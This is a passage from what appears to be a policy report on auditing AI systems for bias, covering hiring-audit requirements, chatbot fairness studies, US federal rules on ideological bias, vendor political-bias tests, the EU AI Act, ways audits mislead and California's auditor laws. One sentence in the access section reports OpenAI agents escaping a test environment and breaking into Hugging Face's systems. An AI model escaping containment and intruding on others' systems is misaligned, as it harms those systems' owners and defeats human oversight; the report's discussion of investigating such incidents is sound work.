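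*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) defines recruiting agents as systems that keep track of a task, use tools such as web search, and choose their next step based on what they find. Some can also contact people. Zhao and Wei argue that testing how well a model matches one CV with one job cannot show how a whole search will turn out. None of the 40 works they analysed evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. Morla and colleagues call the models they tested agents, but the models made each decision from a single prompt and did not search for or contact anyone.

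Bias can build up over the steps of a search. Suppose an agent finds suitable women at 0.9 times the rate of suitable men, messages those it finds at 0.9 times the rate, and recommends those who reply at 0.9 times the rate. Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole search fails it, with an overall ratio of about 0.73 if men and women reply equally often. An auditor could place matched profiles in a test database and record which ones the agent finds, opens and contacts. New York does not require this, because its law excludes people who have not yet applied.

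### What the audit must contain

An audit of a language model used in hiring should contain:

1. The exact model version, its randomness setting, the dates of the tests, and the changes that will trigger a new audit, such as a new model or prompt.
2. The full prompt that the employer uses, including any text about the company or instructions to be selective, with the job advertisements.
3. Every other part of the system, such as the CV parser and the cut-off, and who controls each.
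4. The source of the test CVs, who or what wrote them, and how the auditor chose the names, including how common they are.
5. For each counterfactual comparison, the number of CVs that succeeded in both versions, in only one and in neither.
6. The number of runs per CV, and how often the decision changed when nothing else did.
7. Selection rates, impact ratios and the number of real applicants in each group, at the cut-off the employer uses.
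8. Results for signals other than names and for age and disability, with a list of the groups that the auditor did not test.
9. A comparison of equally good CVs written by people and by different models.
10. What recruiters see, how often they overrule the model, and the selection rates after they have decided.
11. For an agent, a log of its searches, the profiles it opened and the people it contacted.
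12. Stored copies of the inputs and answers, so that someone else can check the figures after the vendor has withdrawn the model.

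## Auditing a general-purpose chatbot, and the US federal rule on ideological bias

When a language model screens job applicants, an auditor can count how many it accepts from each group. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as drafting a letter, planning a trip or asking about a tax proposal. In these uses the chatbot selects nobody, so there is no selection rate or impact ratio. It can still give some people worse answers than others or lean towards one side in politics. Since 2025, the US government has had a rule against political slant in the chatbots it buys.

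### Unequal outcomes and unequal answers

When hiring or lending software favours one group, people in other groups lose jobs or loans. A chatbot can do harm even when it isn't deciding who gets something. Its answers might reflect stereotypes, as when it advises Mary to become a nurse and John, who asked the same question, to become a doctor. They might contain more errors for users from one group. Or they might give every user the same one-sided account of a political dispute, which an auditor can't detect by changing the user's name and comparing the answers.

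New York's audit rule covers none of this, and the EU's high-risk rules apply only if a company uses the chatbot for a listed purpose, such as recruitment. Unequal answers can still lead to unequal outcomes. If chatbots steer women away from engineering, for example, fewer women will apply for engineering jobs.

### How to score an open-ended answer

Auditors usually start with a counterfactual test, in which they give the chatbot pairs of prompts that differ only in one detail, such as the user's name or political views. Human raters or a second language model then judge whether the two answers differ in a way that matters. Each part of this method can introduce errors.

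A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so a single pair proves very little. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study by OpenAI of its own models, use the example of a request for project ideas for "ECE". This can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, a woman will get the education answer and a man the engineering answer purely by chance, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones. If *p* is the chance that a woman gets the education answer and *q* is the chance that a man does:

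net rate = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

When both chances are 50%, the net rate is zero. If they are 60% for women and 40% for men, 36% of pairs fit the stereotype and 16% reverse it, so the net rate is 20%. Small changes in wording can also affect the result. Replacing "5" with "some" in the ECE request removed the difference between names, so an auditor needs many prompts as well as many runs.

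Human raters are slow and often disagree, and a company can't show them its users' private chats. A model can judge hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers, but it also makes mistakes. When OpenAI's researchers told their judge model which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups and having the model match each answer to a group. They also showed it each pair in both orders, because the order can affect its judgment.

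Even a small error rate matters when real stereotypes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs contain a harmful stereotype, and the judge finds them all but also flags 1% of the others. It will report about 1,100 cases, 11 times the true number. Subtracting the reversed pairs removes these false alarms if they are equally common in both directions. The subtraction doesn't help if the judge mistakes a harmless pattern for a harmful one, such as stories that feature a heroine when the user is a woman. Eloundou and colleagues checked their judge against human raters. The judge and the raters agreed closely on gender but less well on race, so the study's results on race are less reliable.

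The choice of task can also change which model looks best. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, tested five models on medical prompts. When the models invented patients with particular diseases, Grok 3 came closer than Gemini 2.5 Pro to the actual racial mix of people with those diseases. Gemini did better when the models diagnosed real cases in which the researchers changed only the patient's race. It produced two statistically significant differences, and Grok 3 produced eight.

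### Stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers

The OpenAI study used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers sent up to January 2024. The researchers generated new answers to the first message of a chat as if the user had a different first name. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, mainly because a memory feature stored it. The study covered six models, 66 common tasks, two genders and four racial groups.

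The judge found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of the answers. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, after subtracting the reversed ones. They were most common when users asked for a story, a task on which GPT-3.5-turbo's rate was above 2%. Every other model's rate was below 1% on every task. The researchers also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large then.

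These results are reassuring but have limits. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 stereotyped pairs in every million. The 66 tasks cover only about a third of prompts, and changing a name does not show how the chatbot responds to differences in dialect or in the topics people raise. OpenAI tested its own products on private chats, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, but they can reuse the method because the study explains how to simulate ChatGPT with any user profile.

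### An atlas of bias in agents

Software agents that book, buy and write for users make many small choices, which an auditor can count. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in these choices. They paired each of 268 activities from a US time-use survey with race, gender identity and political ideology, giving 804 combinations. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 different characters from each group and chose an option as each one.

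The researchers measured the gap between the groups that chose an option most and least often, and kept 506 cases in which the gap was statistically significant. In one, only 25% of "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other political groups did. In 20 cases about how to contact an organisation, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 39.9% of the time, against 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made the same assumption about its user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving the user with less of a record to support a complaint.

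The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. If a scenario produced no significant gap, the model could write up to three more. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased model could produce a "significant" gap in up to 19% of combinations (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 150 of the 804. But chance can't explain most of the results. The researchers ran 306 of the cases on two other models, and the groups came out in the same relative order more than 90% of the time. A more serious limitation is that the model played a character from each group, which may have led it to exaggerate. An agent serving a real person might behave differently.

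Alexander and colleagues then showed the 306 cases, two at a time, to 500 US adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review for bias. The size of the gap had almost no relation to a case's priority for race and gender identity (correlations of 0.04 and 0.06), and only a weak one for political ideology (0.26). People gave more weight to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which every member of a group chose the same way.

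People may still care about the size of a gap. With 20 characters per group, a gap usually has to reach about 20 percentage points to be significant, so participants probably never saw a small one. The crowd's ranking is also an unreliable guide to harm. Participants who compared the same pair of cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some also dismissed a case because it matched their own stereotypes. When female characters were more likely than male ones to sound a siren at a stranger on the doorstep, one participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was fitting.

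### The federal rule on ideological bias

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that it not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

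The order mostly uses "bias" to mean something different from the gaps that a bias audit measures. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, so it treats some of the ideas behind bias audits as ideology. This fits the administration's retreat from disparate impact. But the order also counts discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so a model that favoured Black or female job applicants, as several did in name-swap experiments, would presumably violate it.

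The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Under its memorandum, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must ask for four things when they invite bids for a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores
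- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include a test for political bias. If the planned use calls for more, as with a chatbot for the public, an agency may also request the vendor's bias tests and methods, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and any changes made to comply with foreign rules. A reseller may have little of this information unless the developer cooperates.

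The agency decides whether the model complies. The memorandum does not require the agency to test the model itself, hire an independent auditor or publish its reasons. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order it can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The rule does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there.

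### How agencies apply it

The OMB memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies have applied it in different ways.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closest to requiring a bias audit. It requires an impact assessment before purchase, and validation tests, including tests for bias, before the system goes into use. Contractors must look for demographic as well as ideological bias, confirm every year that the system still complies, and summarize their results on request. The department can withhold payment if they fail to correct a violation. But the contractor tests its own product, and the contract is unclear about who chooses the questions, since it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined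 test suites".

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, has softened its version. Its March 2026 draft would have let the government test a model for bias without disclosing how, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and other large technology companies still had major objections to a revised draft. Their concerns included the "unbiased AI principles".

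The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend the model at any time. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The clause also caps what a contractor pays for removing a model at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

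The Pentagon's memo of 20 October 2026 treats the White House directives as mandatory but lets buyers adapt its template contracts, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The Pentagon's January AI strategy had called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objected that the strategy made objectivity a primary purchasing criterion without defining it.

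### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025, and each used a language model as the judge.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500: five on each of 100 topics, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 paired prompts, with each pair approaching a topic from the left and the right |
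| What it measures | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Whether both sides get equally good answers, whether the answers address opposing views, and how often the model refuses |
| Main judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |

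OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero, so what score should count as a pass is unclear. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

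OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers showed political bias. Most questions have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one question in 1,000 were political and the chatbot slanted 5% of its answers to those, the overall rate would be 0.005%.

AINews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* reports how Claude compared with other companies' models. Anthropic released its method so that others could repeat the test, which matters because its own model scored its competitors' models. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 rescored a sample of 250 prompts. The two sets of scores differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral answer that did not do what the user had asked.

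Both companies have since replaced the models they tested. Even within one company, new scores may not be directly comparable with old ones, because graders and test questions change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives this warning about the company's safety tests.

The two tests can also give the same model conflicting results. Suppose a chatbot writes a passionate essay supporting whatever political opinion a user expresses, left or right. It could do well on Anthropic's comparison because both sides get equal effort, but OpenAI's judge would give it a lower score for amplifying the user's views. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no consensus on how to measure" political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

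### Should the government require neutrality?

A government that relies on a language model has good reason to care about slant. Suppose an agency uses one to summarise 50,000 public comments on a proposed rule. If the model consistently describes one side's arguments more sympathetically, it could influence the outcome without any official choosing that side, and nobody would notice from reading a single summary. The federal order on ideological bias leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to private customers. Its requirement that vendors be open about ideological judgements is a modest demand of a company that wants public money, because vendors can meet it by disclosing their instructions to the model, test results or similar documents.

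Someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and the order partly settles this already. It singles out one set of ideas as dogma, including systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether a balanced summary of that research would put its contract at risk. The vendor might also worry about training that reduces gender stereotypes, because the order criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". A later administration could keep the same rule and name different dogmas.

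The two principles can also conflict. Suppose one party says crime has risen and the other says it has fallen, and reliable statistics show a fall. Giving both claims equal support would look neutral but would mislead the user. OMB's memorandum gives no method for resolving such cases and no threshold for acceptable bias. The government has the right to run its own tests, which would be more useful if it published the questions and scoring rules, because vendors could then check the results and correct their models.

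A narrower requirement would be easier to defend. An agency could choose prompts from its own work, have people with different political views score the answers, and publish the results before it buys. The scorers would still disagree about some answers, but readers could see which ones. Currently, an agency can ask for only the four basic items and approve a chatbot without seeing any results on political bias.

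### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer must prepare technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Annex XI requires this documentation to describe the training data and, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from these documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

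Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider. But the Act doesn't require any developer of a general-purpose model to calculate an impact ratio or reach a particular bias score, and it has no counterpart to the US rule on ideological neutrality.

A company that builds such a model into recruitment software becomes the provider of a high-risk system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law then treats the model and the product separately. The developer remains responsible for the model, while the company that sells the software must meet the high-risk requirements for the whole product. A developer that sells its own recruitment tool has both sets of duties.

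The recruitment company can't meet its duties by pointing to the developer's low score for stereotypes in stories, which is weak evidence of how the finished product ranks nurses or welders. It usually can't inspect the data used to build the model, so it depends on the developer's documents and on tests of its own product. Those tests are harder if the product is an agent that adapts as it works. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements.

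## How an audit can mislead, and what an outsider can check

Recruitment companies that rely on a developer's test results, and applicants who read a bias audit on an employer's careers page, have to decide how far to believe figures that someone else produced. Both might ask who verified the audit, but verification covers four separate questions, and someone who has checked one may know nothing about the others.

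| Question | What can go wrong | What a second party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor test the right system? | The audit covers an old version or different settings | An identifier for the exact version, and a way to compare it with the system in use |
| Are the data real? | Records are invented, altered or missing | Access to the original records, and to some of the applicants behind them |
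| Is the arithmetic right? | The ratios don't match the counts | The number of applicants and selections in each group, and the formula |
| Does the conclusion follow? | A correct ratio supports too broad a claim | The cut-off, the number of people of unknown group, and every analysis the auditor tried |

The arithmetic in an audit is the easiest part to check. Anyone with the counts can redo the division, which is how Gerchick and colleagues caught selection rates in New York audits that didn't match the figures beside them. It is harder to check which system was audited. The audits often lacked a version number, so when a tool's ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, the researchers could not tell whether the tool had changed or only the applicants. A company could also show auditors a different system from the one in use, and an outsider could not detect that from a version number on the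 report.

Checking the data means tracing records in both directions. If a company invented 5% of the applicant records in its file, an auditor who picked 50 records at random and looked for the people behind them would find at least one fake record about 92% of the time. But this check would not reveal applicants whom the company had left out. To find them, the auditor has to start with people known to have applied and look for them in the file.

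Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record that an outsider could check later. The record lists what an AI system claimed, the source, how the claim was checked, who checked it and when. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the source, so that later changes can be detected. Kadaboina acknowledges that the record cannot show that the source was genuine in the first place, or that a decision was fair. If a commercial language model did the scoring, rerunning the test may not be a reliable check, because the model's answers can vary.

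The last question depends on details that rarely appear in a published table. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) reviewed their own tests of whether AI safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The tests covered two models and five benchmarks, and no result met all the conditions they had set for a confirmed finding. They warn that technical choices that readers can't see can create an audit's conclusion. Their work concerned safety benchmarks, but a bias auditor makes similar choices, such as how many times to run each CV through the system.

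### What each kind of access reveals

Under New York's rule, auditors normally work from outcome data, the records of a tool's decisions about actual applicants. These records show the tool's effect at the cut-off the employer used, but they cannot show whether a rejected woman would have advanced under a man's name.

The company also decides how many records to hand over, and Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it may have a reason to provide few. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, having fewer records helps the company. For example, if the company handed over only half the records in the earlier case of 400 men and 300 women, they might show 50 of 200 men and 27 of 150 women selected. The impact ratio would still be 0.72, but z would fall from about 2.2 to 1.6, so the gap would no longer be statistically significant.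 If the auditor instead presumed bias until the company disproved it, the company would need plenty of data to clear its tool and so would have a reason to provide more.

An auditor with query access can submit invented applications and see the results. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. Query access allows counterfactual tests, works before anyone has used the tool, and doesn't depend on the software's internal design. They argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. But an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developers intended, whether they worked carefully, or how to fix a problem.

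Training data can show that a group is missing or that past managers rated it harshly, but not how the finished tool behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data. Details of the training procedure show what the developers designed the software to optimize. Around 2017, for instance, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's staff later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who saw the formula early might have questioned it. In hiring, such details could show that a tool was learning to predict managers' ratings rather than the quality of people's work.

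Access to the model itself lets an auditor examine its internal calculations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this helps. They built 1,650 small models with known gaps between two groups, then trained other networks to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest of these auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing inside the models reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

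A gap in selection rates is a difference between two averages, so an outsider can calculate it from the tool's outputs alone. The main difficulty is sampling error. If a tool selects about half of each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 percentage points with 100 queries per group and 1.4 points with 10,000.

Internal access mattered much more when Goyal and colleagues asked whether the answers a developer reported were genuine. Auditing networks that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. With full access, they scored about 0.7 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result qualifies an earlier claim by Sarah Cen, who co-wrote the study. In 2024, Cen and Alur wrote that results from queries are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor is querying the system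 in use. They also listed manipulation as a problem for future work.

Even full access to a model has limits. In a separate experiment on large language models, detectors that read the models' internal activity scored 0.99 at spotting the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new types.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies resist giving auditors access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data, and the law partly supports them. California's main privacy law states that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to reveal trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires audits to protect confidential information. The risks are real. As Goyal and colleagues note, people have used ordinary query access to copy the abilities of commercial models and to extract text from their training data. Applicants' files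 contain addresses, work histories and sometimes details of illness. But if the groups are large enough, a table of selection rates reveals neither how a model works nor what is in anyone's file, so these objections are a poor reason to withhold the results.

As a compromise, auditors can work on the company's premises, or through a connection that runs their tests without releasing the model. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider the second arrangement. Either way, the company can restrict what auditors examine and publish. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, both sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove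 any non-public information from the report. This was a security investigation, but a bias auditor under the same terms could not run counterfactual tests on the main model.

A regulator could instead write its own test applications and require the company to run them. It would not need to see the model or any real applicant's file, but it would need new applications for each audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a certificate may apply only to the data used in the audit. Invented applications also cannot show the selection rates among the people who actually apply to a particular employer.

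### What a cryptographic proof can and cannot show

Cryptography lets an outsider check a figure without seeing the model that produced it or trusting the company or its auditor. The company first publishes a "commitment", a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the model but will not match if the company later substitutes another. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The statement could be that the committed model, given a certain set of applications, selected 25% of the men and 18% of the women.

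Researchers have built several such systems. *FairProof* (2024) proves that a company calculated a fairness certificate correctly for a hidden model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also hides the training data but reveals the model's general design. *FairZK* (2025) produced a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Language models are far larger, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as still too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

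Secure hardware is more practical for large models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the company and the auditor load the model, the test and the data into a protected part of a computer that neither can look inside. The hardware signs the result, which goes into a public registry. A prototype worked with the language model Llama-3.1. But everyone has to trust the hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the checker wants to rely on mathematics alone, and secure hardware where people are willing to trust it.

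Neither method guarantees a good audit. A valid proof or signature does not show that:

- The applications came from real people. If a company tests its model on 1,000 invented applicants, it can truthfully prove a ratio of 0.95 for them.
- Applicants received their decisions from the committed model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) needs a separate step to check this.
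- The measure was suitable. *FairProof*, for example, certifies that a model treats similar individuals similarly, which is compatible with a low impact ratio.
- Recruiters used the scores fairly.

A proof therefore shows that the arithmetic is correct and helps to establish which system the auditor tested, but it doesn't answer the other two questions. These methods also require companies to cooperate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls the methods intrusive and technically restrictive, and says they have yet to be adopted.

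### Choosing the best-looking result

An audit can mislead even if every published number is correct. An auditor has to decide which months to cover, which jobs to combine and how to treat applicants who withdrew. Suppose there are ten independent ways to cut the data, and a biased tool has a 30% chance of looking clean under each. The chance that it looks clean under at least one is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

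With three cuts the chance is 66%. Different cuts share many of the same applicants, so their results are not independent and the true chance is lower. But a company that runs all ten and publishes the best one will still look much fairer than it is. New York lets auditors leave out certain periods, as Cen and Alur note, but the summary must disclose this.

Scientists call this kind of searching "p-hacking" when the goal is a publishable result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) applies the idea to audits and finds that companies can search among cuts of the data or among measures of fairness. The usual safeguards against p-hacking work for cuts of the data. Suppose a regulator presumes bias and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a tool. Ten independent attempts would raise that risk to 40%. Limiting the risk on each attempt to 0.5% would bring the total back to about 5%.

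This correction works only if the regulator knows how many attempts the company made. It also does little about a company that switches from selection rates to error rates, because either choice is defensible. A better safeguard is to make the company file its plan with the regulator before anyone looks at the data. The EU AI Act requires providers to define their metrics before testing, but most of them assess themselves, so possibly nobody else knows when they chose the metrics.

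### The company chooses and pays the auditor

A company can also try several auditors until one approves its tool, which accountants call "opinion shopping". If three auditors each had an independent 40% chance of approving a doubtful tool, a company that tried all three would have a 78% chance of getting an approval. Lam and colleagues, who audit AI systems themselves, say that little or nothing stops AI auditors from winning clients by making their audits easy to pass. An auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business to one that doesn't.

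Professional standards reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Financial auditing has had them for generations, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as evidence that auditors must be independent and disclose conflicts of interest. It also suggests that an audit regime should either openly exclude some kinds of deception or pay for unusually deep access and testing.

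Lam and colleagues list several safeguards, including making auditors liable for false assurance and having the government select them. Government selection addresses the incentive most directly. The company could still pay for the audit, as long as a regulator assigned the auditor and the company could not replace it after a bad result. The Digital Services Act has a milder rule, which bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

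### Can a weak audit do more harm than none?

Some critics argue that a weak audit is worse than no audit because it gives people false confidence in a bad system. They call this "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in software that US crime laboratories use to link DNA samples to suspects. A published standard sets out how laboratories should test the software before they use it in criminal cases. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever testing revealed failures.

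Jin and colleagues examined five audit reports, all of which could be read as meeting the standard. But the reports avoided describing errors as failures, set no such restrictions, and left out details outsiders would need to verify their claims. The standard allowed this partly because it listed issues for laboratories to "address" or "consider" without specifying what tests to run. At least one federal court has nevertheless counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results, so the audit helped a questionable kind of evidence reach a jury.

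The usual defence of imperfect audits is that they still produce records and sometimes lead to penalties. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which also discusses audit washing, gives the example of the UK data protection regulator fining TikTok for misusing children's data. The fine is weak support for audits that companies commission themselves, because the regulator chose its own target and had the power to punish it.

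New York provides better support, because publication exposed its worst audits. But publication was barely enough. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared from a website before they could verify their copy of the data.

The reply therefore holds for published audits but not for private ones. An employer that advertises that its tool "passed" but keeps the report private reassures the public without giving it a record to check. Lawmakers could get most of the benefit with less of the harm by requiring companies to publish the counts and by banning words such as "passed" or "bias-free" unless the audit applied a public standard that a tool could fail.

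### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Makes audits comparable and limits the auditor's discretion | Auditors can follow the wording and miss the purpose |
| Public register | Preserves results and exposes missing or altered audits | False data look the same as true data |
| Random re-audits | Catches auditors who are often careless | Will probably miss a single fraud |
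| Protected researcher access | Finds problems that the law did not anticipate | Coverage depends on researchers' interests and funding |

Lam and colleagues want AI audits to work like financial ones. The auditor would check a company's evidence against published criteria and verify that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor would then publish an opinion on each criterion. Their criteria for New York go beyond the law by requiring the company to make someone responsible for bias, give that person influence over the product, and assess the tool's risks. If the assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio reflects that. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to be trained and accredited, and California has now passed a law on who may do this work.

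Fixed criteria help only if they are well worded, as the DNA standard shows. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify the minimum tests and who must do them, and that people other than its users help write it. Criteria should also give auditors a clear way to express doubt. A financial auditor who lacks sufficient evidence can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which means readers should not treat the audit as approval. An AI auditor who doesn't know the race of most applicants should be able to do the same instead of announcing a pass.

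A public register of audits would cost little. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency before using a tool, in a machine-readable format and with the tool's version number. The agency would keep old audits online. The NYCLU, a New York civil liberties group, has already done part of this work by creating a public repository, because the audits were hard to find. A register would let anyone check the arithmetic and see which employers had filed nothing, though it could not show whether those employers used a tool the law covers.

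Random re-audits would also test the data. Suppose an agency repeats a random 5% of all audits. An auditor who signs 40 careless audits has an 87% chance that at least one will be repeated, but an auditor who falsifies a single audit has only a 5% chance. The penalty for falsification would therefore have to be severe, such as a ban from the profession. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US body that oversees the firms that audit listed companies, is a partial model. The agency would need staff who can run the tests, and auditors would have to keep their data and a working copy of the model.

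Independent researchers don't have a client to please and can look for problems outside the official criteria, such as bias by age or disability, but they usually have little access. The Digital Services Act gives some researchers special access to the data of very large platforms, but it probably covers few hiring tools. A law giving researchers similar access to hiring software would need to protect them from lawsuits and blocked accounts when they submit test applications, and require that applicants' files be kept on secure systems.

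If a government could afford only one of these remedies, the register would be the best choice. The others partly depend on it, because an agency cannot randomly sample audits it has never received, and researchers need to know which tools employers use before they can ask to test them.

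## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 will require some AI auditors to join a public state register from 2029, but there will be no public register of their audits. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved assessors whom companies may choose to hire. Neither law mentions bias, but both are broad enough to affect people who test hiring software for it.

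### SB 813: assessors approved by the state

SB 813 calls the assessors independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying the metrics and methods to use. California's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies. The law doesn't list which risks an IVO may assess, so a firm that specialises in assessing discrimination could apply.

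Applicants must set out their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying only if it passes, but a company with a bad result can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

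The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work, keep poor records or have conflicts of interest. Companies may therefore have no IVO to hire before 2028.

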